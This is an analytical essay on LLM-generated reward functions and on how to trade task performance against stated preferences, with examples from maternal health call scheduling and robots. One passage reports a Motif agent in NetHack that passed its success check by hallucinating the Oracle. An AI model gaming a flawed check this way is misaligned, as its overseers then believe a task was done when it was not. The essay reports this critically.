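The features in the generated function often didn't match those in the yardstick. Precision is the share of the function's features that also appear in the yardstick, and recall is the share of the yardstick's features that the function uses. After the final round, precision ranged from 0.06 to 0.96 and was below 0.5 for six commands, although Behari and colleagues describe both measures as "consistently high". For the command to favour women who don't own their phone, precision was 0.11 and recall was 0.17.

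Precision was lowest, at 0.06, for an ambiguous command to infer "technical challenges in reaching the phone". The yardstick favoured mothers whose husband or family owned the phone. One of Gemini's functions also favoured illiterate mothers and those who wanted evening calls. A later one required the husband to own the phone and the mother to have a link to a health organisation. These guesses are defensible, and some of the yardsticks are guesses too. For example, the yardstick for women who "work early in the morning and late at night" favoured those who had asked for calls between 8:30 and 10:30 a.m. or between 12:30 and 3:30 p.m.

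Yet the two commands with the lowest precision scored 0.97 and 0.92. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have found other features that correlate with the right ones, but they did not test this. A high score does not show that the function follows the command, though a health official who read the code could spot the wrong features.

Behari and colleagues also prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can find the best weights on a grid of powers of a fixed number. The proof assumes that the relevant features are already known and that outcomes look better whenever the weights move closer to the right ones. It shows that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't show that Gemini is one. Four candidates per command would also be too few for such a search to get far.

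### Training a small model to write the rewards

A non-profit may be unable to send sensitive data to a company's model, and smaller open models are worse at revising their own work. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained Phi-3 Mini, an open model with about three billion parameters, to write the reward function in one attempt.

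They collected 190 commands and had GPT-4o mini write 20 candidate functions for each. They used the Whittle index to work out the call schedule for each candidate. They then sampled 50 pairs of functions per command, 9,500 in all. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o mini ten times which function had produced the better outcome, so the dataset's "human preferences" are a language model's judgments.

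Phi-3 learned from the pairs through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely, and the other less likely, relative to a reference version of the model. Kim and colleagues changed how much each judgment counts. Let $q$ be the fraction of the ten judgments that favour function A over function B. If Phi-3 already leans towards A, training replaces $q$ with the more pessimistic

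$$\hat{p} = \max\left\{0,\; q - \sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}\right\}$$

where $\rho$ sets the amount of caution. If Phi-3 leans towards B, the adjustment goes the other way. With $\rho = 0.1$, a 6–4 vote for A becomes about 0.45, so it no longer pushes Phi-3 further towards A. A 9–1 vote becomes about 0.81 and still does.

The adjustment leaves a unanimous vote at 1, so it guards against a judge that answers inconsistently but not against one that makes the same mistake ten times. A companion paper, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), explains that the adjustment has no effect when each pair has only one yes-or-no label.

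In a simulation with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week, using the measures from Behari and colleagues, ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 5,465 and the best cautious version earned 5,797. The latter came within 5% of the Decision-Language Model, which ran on the much larger Gemini 2.0 and earned 6,073. GPT-4o mini also compared each method's call schedule with the one from the preferred function in the dataset. It chose the Decision-Language Model's schedule in 24.8% of cases, ordinary DPO's in 15.4% and the cautious versions' in 13.5% to 17.7%.

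The evidence that caution helps with noisy preferences is weak. When the researchers mixed in 30% reversed preferences, the average reward rose to 5,707 for ordinary DPO and 5,905 for the best cautious version. They suggest that the labels were already unreliable and that the extra noise kept the model from fitting them too closely. The gain in speed is clearer. Phi-3 writes its function once, however many mothers are in the programme, while the Decision-Language Model takes longer as the number of mothers grows because it simulates every candidate.

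The output is still a line of code that people can check. For the command to prefer young and elderly women, the cautious version wrote a function that starts with $s$, adds 3 for the relevant age bands and adds 2 for low education, which the command never mentioned. A more basic flaw is that the bonuses, as printed, are not multiplied by $s$, so a mother earns them whether or not she listens. Because a call can't change her age or education, the bonuses add the same amount to calling and not calling, and her Whittle index doesn't change. The printed line may be an abbreviation of the actual code, but if it isn't, the preference has no effect on the schedule.

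### Scoring behaviour directly

A language model can also provide the reward directly. After each step, a program sends it the owner's instruction and a short description of the situation, such as "The robot is on the flower bed. The parcel is not urgent." The model returns −1 if the robot has violated the instruction and 0 otherwise. The designer multiplies this score by a weight $\beta$ and adds the result to the task reward. The robot avoids the flowers if $\beta$ is above about 2.4.

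An early example is *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), in which Minae Kwon and colleagues had GPT-3 judge whether an agent's behaviour matched a user's description or examples. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks for a score at every step and combines it with the task reward and a bonus for novelty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{extrinsic}} + \beta_{\text{vae}}\, r_{\text{novelty}} + \beta_{\text{llm}}\, r_{\text{llm}}$$

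That formula is meant to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but it could also express a preference. The task reward, $r_{\text{extrinsic}}$, stays unchanged, and the designer uses $\beta_{\text{llm}}$ to set explicitly how much the preference counts against it. If the score were used only as a potential, the optimal policies would stay the same, so the preference could not lead an optimal agent to give up any task reward.

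The owner can inspect less of the judgment itself. They can read the descriptions and scores, but no written rule connects the two. A thousand sensible scores for routine parcels don't show how the model will treat one that is "fairly urgent". The score also depends on what the description includes. If the program never mentions flowers, the model can't penalize trampling them.

The other drawback is that calling a language model is expensive and slow. Su and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4 call costs between 1 and 10 cents and takes 1 to 10 seconds. At those rates, scoring every step of a million-step training run would cost $10,000 to $100,000 and, with one call at a time, take between 12 days and nearly four months. Cheaper and faster models reduce both figures, and so does scoring whole episodes instead of steps. Developers can also train a small network on a sample of the language model's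 scores and use it to score the rest.

Several models from 2026, including RoboReward and TOPReward, score a robot's progress directly. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, object that such models measure progress on the task but not how the robot does it. Such a model would give the short cut a high score even though it goes through the flowers.

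### Learning the reward from comparisons

The usual formula for fitting a reward to comparisons, which Lin and colleagues applied to pairs of states, makes the difference in reward between two options depend on how consistently the judges prefer one of them. If the detour wins 80% of its comparisons with the short cut, the fitted scores differ by about 1.4. If it wins 95%, they differ by about 2.9. If the designer adds this difference to the return from the task, the detour rises from 5.9 to about 7.3 in the first case and about 8.8 in the second, while the short cut stays at 8.1. The robot therefore takes the detour only in the second case, even though nobody has said how much delay the flowers are worth.

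Motif, which Martin Klissarov and colleagues developed for the dungeon game NetHack, used a language model to make the comparisons. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) describes its three phases. First, the language model receives pairs of observations from the game and labels one, the other or neither as preferred. A program then fits a reward model to these labels. Finally, the agent trains on the reward model, which takes much less computation than calling the language model at every step.

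People can check the individual comparisons, but the reward fitted to them is usually a neural network that they can't read. They can still test whether it predicts comparisons it wasn't trained on. When *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) tried Motif in a new setting and added its reward to the task reward, the reward model correctly predicted only 50.2% of these comparisons, about the same as chance. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, hadn't been told the task and wrongly assumed that the agent had to go to a particular place.

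Keeping the task reward can also fail, because that reward may itself be flawed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a Motif agent that had to reach a character called the Oracle. The agent found a substance that made its own character hallucinate, and the game's check accepted a hallucinated Oracle next to the agent as success. The methods researchers had tried before had not exposed this flaw in the task reward.

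Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, used comparisons to make an agent follow an instruction. The agent had to unlock a door, and they told the language model they wanted the agent to drop the key exactly three times first. A program summarised each attempt in words, the model chose between summaries, and a small network learned a reward from those choices, with success, number of steps and number of key drops as its inputs. The trained agent followed the instruction and did about as well on the task as agents without the instruction. However, the learned reward replaced the environment's, so the agent was rewarded for success only because the model preferred successful attempts.

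### Forty-nine choices by a person

People's comparisons can also guide a language model that writes reward functions as code. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, In-Context Preference Learning. The language model reads a description of the task and the environment and writes six working reward functions. An agent trains on each, and a person watches a video of each result and picks the best and the worst. The model then receives the reward functions behind those two videos, the values of their components during training, and a summary of how earlier winners differed, and it writes six more.

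Choosing the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds therefore require 45 comparisons, and choosing among the five winners adds four more, for a total of 49.

Yu and colleagues first tested In-Context Preference Learning on nine simulated robot tasks, using a known task score in place of a person's judgment. They did not give this score to the language model, GPT-4. For comparison, they tested three conventional methods that learn a reward from comparisons alone, using between 49 and 15,000 comparisons. All the methods did equally well on the two easiest tasks. On the other seven, no conventional method matched In-Context Preference Learning with any number of comparisons tested. The table shows results for the five tasks that volunteers later tried, with higher scores being better.

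| Task | Best conventional method | GPT-4 without feedback | Simulated preferences | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.231 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.36 | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow hand | 0.32 | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro hand | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

Yu and colleagues claim that In-Context Preference Learning reduces human effort at least thirtyfold. The results support this, but most of the saving comes from the information GPT-4 started with, not from better use of preferences. GPT-4 had the task description and the environment's code, while the conventional methods had neither. On the Shadow hand, a simulated robot hand, GPT-4 scored 9.48 without feedback and 13.23 with preferences. The reported scores are also the best across five repetitions, which means the best of 150 training runs for In-Context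 Preference Learning and the best of five for each conventional method. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this selection favours the strongest candidate, and report that the average score also beat the conventional methods.

The trials with people were small, with five volunteers working on the five tasks in the table. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 18.4% over no feedback, although the five gains they list average 18.0%. The largest gain, 55.4%, was on the quadcopter task, where scores varied between runs by far more than the difference between the average scores with and without feedback. Without the quadcopter, the average gain is about 9%. The volunteers also used the newer GPT-4o, while the scores without feedback match those from the earlier GPT-4 experiment, so part of the gain may be due to the better model.

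The case for asking people is stronger when a task has no usable score. Yu and colleagues wanted a simulated humanoid to jump "like a real human". Many reward functions produced a trick in which it lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy any measure of height above the ground. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes a volunteer who passed over this trick in the first round and chose a humanoid that tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before take-off. Seventeen of 20 other volunteers preferred its jump to the best one produced without feedback. They compared only one video from each method, so the vote is better evidence about those two jumps than about the method in general.

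The volunteer gave up some early task performance for a better style of movement, and no formula determined how much. No separate task reward protected the jump's height, so height counted only as far as the volunteer cared about it. The final reward is readable code, unlike a reward learned in the conventional way. The person has to wait through several hours of training in each round. The method also needs behaviour that people can judge on video, and the researchers left out a robot dog that had to follow random commands because volunteers couldn't tell whether it was obeying.

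### Comparisons along named axes

When a person chooses the better of two videos, the choice doesn't show their reasons. Torne and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one video it picks up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In the other it uses the spatula properly but drops the toast. To say which is better overall, people have to weigh hygiene against success, and they may weigh them differently each time.

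In Freeform Preference Learning, people name the qualities that matter, such as speed, hygiene or care, and say which of two videos is better on each. The parcel robot's owner could prefer the short cut for speed and the detour for the flowers. A reward model based on a vision-language model learns to score a whole attempt $\tau$ on any named quality $l$, written $r(\tau \mid l)$. For the toast task, people compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 judgments under 41 labels, about five per pair. Each judgment took roughly half as long as a single overall comparison, because people made several judgments per viewing, but the five judgments together took longer than one overall comparison.

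The robot's policy receives the scores on all the main axes as inputs and learns which actions go with which scores. A user then requests high scores on the axes they care about. On four tasks with a real robot arm, this method beat the next-best one by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 attempts per method. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast placements of a nut on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The trained policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had.

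The advantage over ordinary comparisons isn't always large. In a simulated task of sorting objects into containers, the method succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% for single overall preferences with the same number of judgments, and the margins of error overlap. A version that averaged the axis scores into one number succeeded only 18% of the time, but it also trained the policy differently, so the averaging may not have caused the low success rate.

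Here, too, the original task reward is no longer a separate term. Completing the task is one of the axes, and people can inspect its score alongside the others. Training doesn't fix the trade-off between the axes, so whoever sets the target scores can choose it after the robot is trained and change it without retraining. The parcel robot's owner could ask for speed on one trip and intact flowers on the next. Asking for the highest score on both may not work, because the robot learns only from combinations of scores that appear in its data. Torne and colleagues still leave it to people to find targets the robot can meet.

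## The price of a preference in task performance

The parcel robot's owner must choose between the short cut, which has a task return of 8.1 but damages the flowers, and the detour, which spares them but returns 5.9. A third policy might wait at the gate for one step before taking the detour, which returns about 5.3. The plain detour is better because it also spares the flowers and delivers sooner. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no available policy is better on one aim without being worse on another. The short cut and the plain detour are both Pareto-optimal, and waiting isn't. The owner still has to choose between the first two by deciding how much delay the flowers are worth.

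### What a weighted sum can reach

The usual way to decide is to add the two aims together. If $U$ is the task utility and $P$ is preference satisfaction, the agent maximises

$$J_w(\pi) = w\,U(\pi) + (1-w)\,P(\pi)$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. The ratio $(1-w)/w$ is the trade-off weight, the amount of task utility the designer will give up for one more unit of preference satisfaction. At $w = 0.8$ it is a quarter of a unit.

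If both weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that was better on one aim and no worse on the other would have a higher sum. The argument fails if one weight is zero. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two actions both earn 0.8 on one aim but earn 0.2 and 0.7 on the other. If all the weight is on the first aim, the actions tie, and the agent may pick the one that earns 0.2 on the second.

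The converse does not hold in general, because some Pareto-optimal policies do not maximise any weighted sum. Suppose three policies have (task utility, preference satisfaction) outcomes of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. Their weighted sums are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4, and the larger of the first two is never below 5. The policy with outcome (4, 4) is therefore not optimal under any weight, even though someone who wants a little of each might well prefer it.

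If the agent can randomise, it can toss a fair coin before each trip to choose between the two extreme policies. It then gets (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both aims. Qiu and colleagues prove that when policies may randomise, the achievable average outcomes form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable. Every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some sum with positive weights. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) states the result under this convexity condition.

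The coin toss yields (5, 5) only on average, so it may not satisfy the person who wanted a compromise. Each trip yields 10 on one aim and nothing on the other, and somebody who needs a tolerable result every time still has reason to want (4, 4). Choosing a weight also cannot single out the coin toss, because (5, 5) is optimal only at $w = 0.5$, where both extreme policies and every mixture of them tie.

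Qiu and colleagues prefer a different formula for this reason. It multiplies each aim's shortfall from its best achievable value by a weight, then selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, it selects (4, 4), whose shortfalls are 6 and 6, over policies with a shortfall of 10. If randomising is allowed, it selects (5, 5). *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of allocation problems, found a smoothed version of the formula more robust than weighted sums on non-convex problems, although it still had trouble where the set of best outcomes had gaps. The drawback is that standard learning algorithms need an objective that sums step-by-step rewards, and the largest shortfall isn't such a sum.

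Xiong and Tambe's *VORTEX* relies on a theorem that a policy is Pareto-optimal "if and only if" it maximises a weighted sum for some weight from 0 to 1. Both directions fail as stated: weights of 0 and 1 can select policies that are not Pareto-optimal, and (4, 4) is Pareto-optimal but maximises no weighted sum. The proof uses the separating hyperplane theorem, which requires convexity. Every Pareto-optimal policy does maximise some weighted sum if the programme can randomise its schedules, makes a fixed number of calls and measures violations with a convex divergence. The paper assumes a convex divergence elsewhere. This result applies to a penalty on the distribution of calls, but a fixed bonus for each call to a favoured group behaves differently.

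### A hundred calls and two groups

Suppose a programme can make 100 calls a week to two groups of 100 people. A call to someone in group A adds 0.6 to the expected number of people engaged, and a call to someone in group B adds 0.5. If $n$ calls go to group B, the task utility is

$$U = 0.6\,(100 - n) + 0.5\,n = 60 - 0.1\,n$$

Without a preference, every call goes to A and $U$ is 60. The manager would like an even split, which lowers $U$ to 55, so five fewer people are engaged each week.

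Now a language model adds a fixed bonus $b$ for each call to B, which makes such a call worth $0.5 + b$. If $b$ is below 0.1, every call still goes to A. If it is above 0.1, every call goes to B. At exactly 0.1, all splits earn the same shaped reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the even one. A bonus of 0.11 therefore results in ten fewer engaged people, twice the loss from an even split, and leaves the calls as lopsided as before. This schedule is not Pareto-optimal for a manager who wants evenness, because the even split is better on both aims. The bonus fails to produce that split because it rewards every call to B, including those beyond an even share.

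The jump comes from the assumption that everyone in a group gains equally. If the gains instead run evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 in A and from 0.4 to 0.6 in B, with the same averages as before, the 100 most useful calls include 75 to A and 25 to B, and each 0.01 of bonus moves another 2.5 calls to B. A bonus of 0.1 produces an even split. It also reduces $U$ much less, from 61.25 to 60, because the calls move from the people in A who gain least among those called to people in B who gain nearly as much. Xiong and Tambe's simulated population lies between these two cases. It has eight types of mother, with 100 identical mothers in each, so a small change in a bonus can redirect calls for a large block of people at once.

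When the gains are uniform, the planner can also produce an even split by tossing a coin for each call, which sends about 50 calls to each group. But the designer has to specify a fair coin, because with a bonus of 0.1, a coin that picks A nine times in ten earns just as much.

The other remedy is a bonus of $2\,(0.5 - s)$, where $s$ is group B's share of the calls already made. The bonus is large when $s$ is small and drops to 0.1 when $s$ reaches 0.45. A planner that assigns calls one at a time therefore settles near 45 calls in 100 for B, and a steeper formula would bring it closer to 50. A reward that stays the same over time cannot do this in general, as *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows for goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state.

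Xiong and Tambe's own derivation leads to a bonus of this kind. With $f$ the function that defines their divergence and $D_{\text{pref}}$ the preferred distribution, it is

$$R_h(z) = -\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda B T}\, f'\!\left(\frac{D_\pi(z)}{D_{\text{pref}}(z)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on task utility, $B$ the number of calls per round and $T$ the number of rounds. The more a group falls short of its preferred share, the larger its bonus. But the derivation is a first-order approximation, accurate only for small changes to the schedule. If a solver treats the bonus as fixed and optimises fully, the two-group programme can swing from all calls to A to all calls to B in one step.

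### Four rules for combining the rewards

A designer can use rules other than a weighted sum. The table shows four rules applied to the two groups, with strict priority listed twice, once for each order.

| Rule | Formula | What someone must supply | Calls to B | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | maximise $U + b\,n$ | the bonus $b$ | 0 or 100 | 60 or 50 |
| Constraint on the preference | maximise $U$ subject to $n \ge 50$ | the target, 50 | 50 on average | 55 |
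| Priority, task first | maximise $U$, then $n$ among ties | the order | 0 | 60 |
| Priority, preference first | maximise $n$, then $U$ among ties | the order | 100 | 50 |
| Floor on task utility | maximise $n$ subject to $U \ge 57$ | the floor, 57 | 30 | 57 |

The weighted sum requires an exchange rate between engaged people and calls, which is the number people find hardest to give. It is also sensitive to small errors. If the true gain in group B is 0.48 rather than 0.5, a bonus of 0.11 chosen to favour B has no effect.

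**A constraint with a learned multiplier.** A constrained problem, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains it, uses one reward as the objective and others to restrict what the policy may do. Here the manager names a coverage target and an algorithm finds the bonus. If $s_k$ is group B's share in week $k$, the bonus $\lambda$ changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k - \eta\,(s_k - 0.5)\}$$

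where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Start at zero with $\eta = 0.08$. Every call goes to A for three weeks while the bonus climbs to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12. In week four every call goes to B and the bonus drops back to 0.08, so in week five every call goes to A again. From then on the schedule alternates. Group B's long-run share approaches a half, but there is never an even week.

In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) analyse nearly the same situation. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another. No fixed weights teach it to do so, because it either neglects a region or stays there permanently, except at one setting where all policies tie. A designer therefore can't just stop training and keep the latest policy. Instead, they give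 the agent the current multipliers as an input and keep updating them after training, so that each multiplier records how far a region has fallen behind. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the targets and that the objective comes close to the best possible, provided some policy can exceed every target. In a test with four regions and required shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, all 100 runs met every target.

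Alternating weeks may be acceptable for phone calls, but in an emergency ward the target would have to apply to each day or shift. Contradictory targets are a worse problem. If the manager demands 60% for each group, no schedule complies and the multipliers rise without limit. Xiong and Tambe give the risk of such conflicts as a reason to treat a preference as an objective rather than a constraint. The target also doesn't limit how much engagement can be lost. If a call to B gained only 0.1, an even split would lose 25 of the 60 engaged people, and the rule would still require it.

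Some methods described as constrained actually optimize a weighted sum. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose examples for a prompt that gives a language model a new fact without disturbing neighbouring ones. They set this up as a constrained problem but kept the multipliers fixed, and they acknowledge that the result is a weighted sum. The method worked well on average, raising successful edits from 87.1% to 91.1% and retention of neighbouring facts from 41.0% to 63.4%. But because the multipliers were fixed, a user couldn't specify a retention level, such as 70%, and expect the method to reach it.

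*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent maximises the first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. Nobody has to decide how much of one reward is worth giving up for the other, because the agent never gives up any of the first. If the task comes first, group B gets no calls, and if the number of calls to B comes first, group A gets none, even if a call to B gained only 0.01. If the manager instead defines the preference as closeness to an even split and puts it first, each group gets exactly 50 calls, however much task performance is lost.

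In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) compare the rules on a path that can cut through an unsafe area, much like the robot's flower bed. A penalty leads to a shorter path that is partly unsafe, and strict priority for safety leads to one that avoids the area entirely. A constraint can give either result, depending on how much risk it permits. They also prove that strict priority always has a policy that is optimal from every starting state and needs no randomising, a guarantee that constrained problems lack. But they consider strict priority suitable only where the aims cannot be traded off, and they think such cases may be less common in practice. It would not suit a manager who asks for "slightly" more of something, because that manager is plainly willing to trade.

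An agent that estimates values from experience will also rarely find actions exactly tied on the first aim, so the second aim may never affect its choice. Designers often add a threshold or some slack, which means they must again choose a number. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods of this kind had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes never reached the goal. In *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent discarded actions that missed a threshold on one aim and picked the fastest of the rest. When chance affected the outcomes, this led to a policy that another available policy dominated.

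Encoding an order of priority in a single reward can also fail in a simpler way. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research ideas, which are scored on a checklist of five primary and four secondary points. If an idea meets at least four primary points, the reward counts only the primary points it meets. Otherwise, it counts every point the idea meets. As printed, the formula gives 7 to an idea that meets three primary and all four secondary points, but only 5 to an idea that meets all nine. It therefore rewards the model for falling short on the primary points, which are supposed to come first.

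The manager can set a floor on task utility by choosing how much loss to accept. If the best achievable utility is 60, accepting a 5% loss puts the floor at 57. Each call moved to B lowers utility by 0.1, so the programme can move 30 calls. A manager probably finds "we can accept losing three engaged people a week" easier to judge than a bonus of 0.11. However, the floor doesn't guarantee any particular coverage, and it depends on an estimate of the best achievable utility. If the planner estimates 65 when the true figure is 60, a 5% loss puts the floor at 61.75, which no schedule can meet.

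Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, set the floor by comparison with another policy. Their agent maximises the task reward plus an extra reward, on condition that it does at least as well on the task as a second agent trained on the extra reward alone. A learned multiplier $\alpha$ turns the reward at each step into

$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{extra}}$$

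and grows whenever the first agent falls behind the second. Twelve graduate students wrote extra rewards for a simulated robot arm that opens a cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the performance that the benchmark's expert reward produces, agents trained on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44 and agents with the floor scored 0.94.

Those extra rewards were meant to help with the task, and the scores measure only the task. The comparison works poorly for a preference that lowers task performance. An agent rewarded only for calls to group B would send all of them there and reach a task utility of 50, a floor that every possible schedule meets. An earlier method that Lee and colleagues discuss compares the agent with one trained on the task reward alone. In the two-group programme, that would raise the floor to 60 and leave group B with no calls. Whoever picks the reference policy therefore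 decides how much task performance the agent can give up for the preference, perhaps without noticing.

### The same weight on different scales

The effect of a weight depends on the units of the rewards. Suppose the programme starts with the task utility and subtracts how far group B's share is from an even split, giving both terms a weight of 1. If it measures the distance as a fraction, the worst possible distance is 0.5, which is too small to offset a difference of ten engaged people, so every call goes to A. If it measures the distance in percentage points, the worst distance is 50 and the best schedule is an even split, even though the manager's wishes are the same.

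Xiong and Tambe set the task reward at 0.8 for a week in which a mother is engaged and 0.2 for a week in which she isn't, so a bonus of 0.02 per call equals a thirtieth of the difference. With the more usual rewards of 1 and 0, it would equal a fiftieth. A language model that writes a bonus without information about the scale of the task reward can't reliably set the trade-off between the task and the preference.

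Small errors in the weights of a reward's terms can seriously harm training. Lee and colleagues looked at three of the students' rewards that gave poor results under ordinary training, and found terms similar to those in the expert reward but with different weights. One student had given the penalty on the robot's movements a weight of 1, where the experts used 7.5. In *GraphAllocBench*, agents also had trouble learning an aim that was rarely rewarded alongside others that were rewarded often, so agents can neglect an aim even when its weight is sensible.

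Designers often rescale rewards to a common range, as developers of language models do in training, but that doesn't remove the choice. Suppose task utility is rescaled so that its worst value, 50, becomes 0 and its best, 60, becomes 1, and B's share of the calls also runs from 0 to 1. With equal weights, the two add up to 1 for every split, so all splits are tied. Any small change to the range would then send all the calls one way or the other.

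### Whether "slightly" can replace a number

A manager might skip these numbers and just ask the programme to "slightly prefer group B". When gains are uniform, each of the following is a reasonable reading of that request.

| Reading of "slightly prefer group B" | Calls to B | Engaged people given up |
|---|---|---|
| B wins when two calls are equally useful | 0 | 0 |
| A gain in B counts 10% more | 0 | 0 |
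| The programme gives up at most 2% of its task utility | 12 | 1.2 |
| B gets 55 of the 100 calls | 55 | 5.5 |
| A gain in B counts 25% more | 100 | 10 |

A person could object to the last line after seeing its result, but "25% more" didn't sound extreme beforehand. The word is still vague in the population where gains differ within each group, but a wrong guess does less harm there. Bonuses of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 give B about 30, 38 and 50 calls, and none reduces the number of engaged people by more than 1.25.

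Language models' interpretations vary as widely as the entries in the table. In Behari and colleagues' tests, the command to "slightly focus" on older mothers produced weights as different as 1.2 to 1 and 21 to 1. When Xiong and Tambe asked for a slight preference for low-income mothers, who made up half the population, those mothers' share of the calls rose from 22% to 75%, which most people would consider a strong preference.

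Besides the stated preference, the published prompt includes an instruction to raise the favoured group's coverage "towards a 50% target" and a suggested range for bonuses of −0.02 to +0.02. As Xiong and Tambe claim, the manager doesn't have to state a weight, but whoever wrote the prompt supplied the target and the range. Their convergence theorem also assumes that the language model's interpretation of the preference corresponds to some implicit weight.

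A prompt can specify a trade-off more precisely if the model is trained to link its wording to particular reward weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train a language model on the two rewards combined with those weights. A user can then change the trade-off by changing the percentages. The prompt still relies on numbers, though, and their effect depends on how the developers scaled the two rewards.

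The manager could also look at results instead of weights. A list could show that 0, 25, 50 or 100 calls to group B would leave 60, 57.5, 55 or 50 people engaged, respectively. The manager wouldn't need to understand reward functions to pick a line from the list, and that choice would set how many fewer people are engaged in exchange for more calls to group B.

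## Adjusting the trade-off through verbal feedback

A manager who reviews a call schedule and asks for a bit more of something is implicitly setting a trade-off weight. VORTEX, Xiong and Tambe's method, automates this exchange. A language model proposes bonuses, a solver finds the best schedule for them, and the model's next prompt includes a written comparison of the last two schedules. In simulation, the method moved calls towards the groups it was meant to favour. Xiong and Tambe present it as a way to choose a trade-off without specifying a weight, but numbers in the prompt serve much the same purpose. Their proof that the method ends at a Pareto-optimal schedule doesn't hold.

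### From a target distribution to a bonus

The derivation starts from the weighted sum

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = \lambda\,U(\pi) - (1-\lambda)\,C(\pi)$$

where $C$ is the divergence between the actual distribution of calls, $D_\pi$, and the preferred one. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$,

$$C(\pi) = \sum_z D_{\text{pref}}(z)\, f\!\left(\frac{D_\pi(z)}{D_{\text{pref}}(z)}\right)$$

A restless-bandit solver can't use $C$ directly. It needs a reward for each call, and $C$ depends on all the calls together. Xiong and Tambe therefore work out how much one more call to group $z$ changes $C$:

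1. If the group's share of the calls rises by a small amount, $C$ changes by that amount times the slope $f'\big(D_\pi(z)/D_{\text{pref}}(z)\big)$.
2. The programme makes $B$ calls in each of $T$ rounds, so one call is a share of $1/(BT)$.
3. One more call to the group therefore changes $J_\lambda$ by $-(1-\lambda)f'/(BT)$, apart from its effect on the task. Dividing by $\lambda$ converts this into units of task reward and gives the bonus formula already quoted:

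$$R_h(z) = -\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda B T}\, f'\!\left(\frac{D_\pi(z)}{D_{\text{pref}}(z)}\right)$$

Suppose low-income mothers get 22% of the calls and the preferred distribution is an even split. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common choice, uses $f(u) = u\log u$, whose slope is $\log u + 1$. That slope is 0.18 for low-income mothers and 1.44 for high-income mothers, so a call to a low-income mother earns the higher bonus. With 400 calls a week for 50 weeks, a gap of 0.03 between the two bonuses corresponds to a trade-off weight $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$ of about 474. Choosing that gap amounts to deciding that removing the whole imbalance, a divergence of 0.17, is worth about 79 units of task reward, compared with the roughly 21,600 units the programme earns over the period.

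Step 1 is a first-order approximation, so the bonus is right only for the schedule used to calculate it. With the same weight, the gap should shrink to about 0.014 when low-income mothers get 36% of the calls, and to zero at 50%. At 75% it should be negative, so high-income mothers should get the larger bonus. The bonuses therefore need recalculating after each round, or the solver can overshoot.

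The bonus must also depend on whether the programme calls the mother. The formula in the main text, $R_{\text{base}} + R_h(z)$, adds the bonus for every mother, called or not, so the total bonus would be the same under every schedule and would have no effect on the choice between them. The appendix corrects this by adding $R_h(z)$ only when the programme calls the mother, and the prompt describes the bonus the same way. With that correction, a bonus of 0.02 raises a mother's Whittle index by exactly 0.02. The main text also omits the minus sign, without which the bonus would favour groups that already get too many calls.

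### One round of the loop

Nobody evaluates this formula while VORTEX is running. Its role is to justify the form of the reward, a fixed amount per call that depends on the mother's group, and the language model supplies the amounts. A round has five steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the prompt and returns six numbers, one each for high and low income, high and low education, and older and younger age. A mother's bonus is the sum of the three numbers that apply to her.
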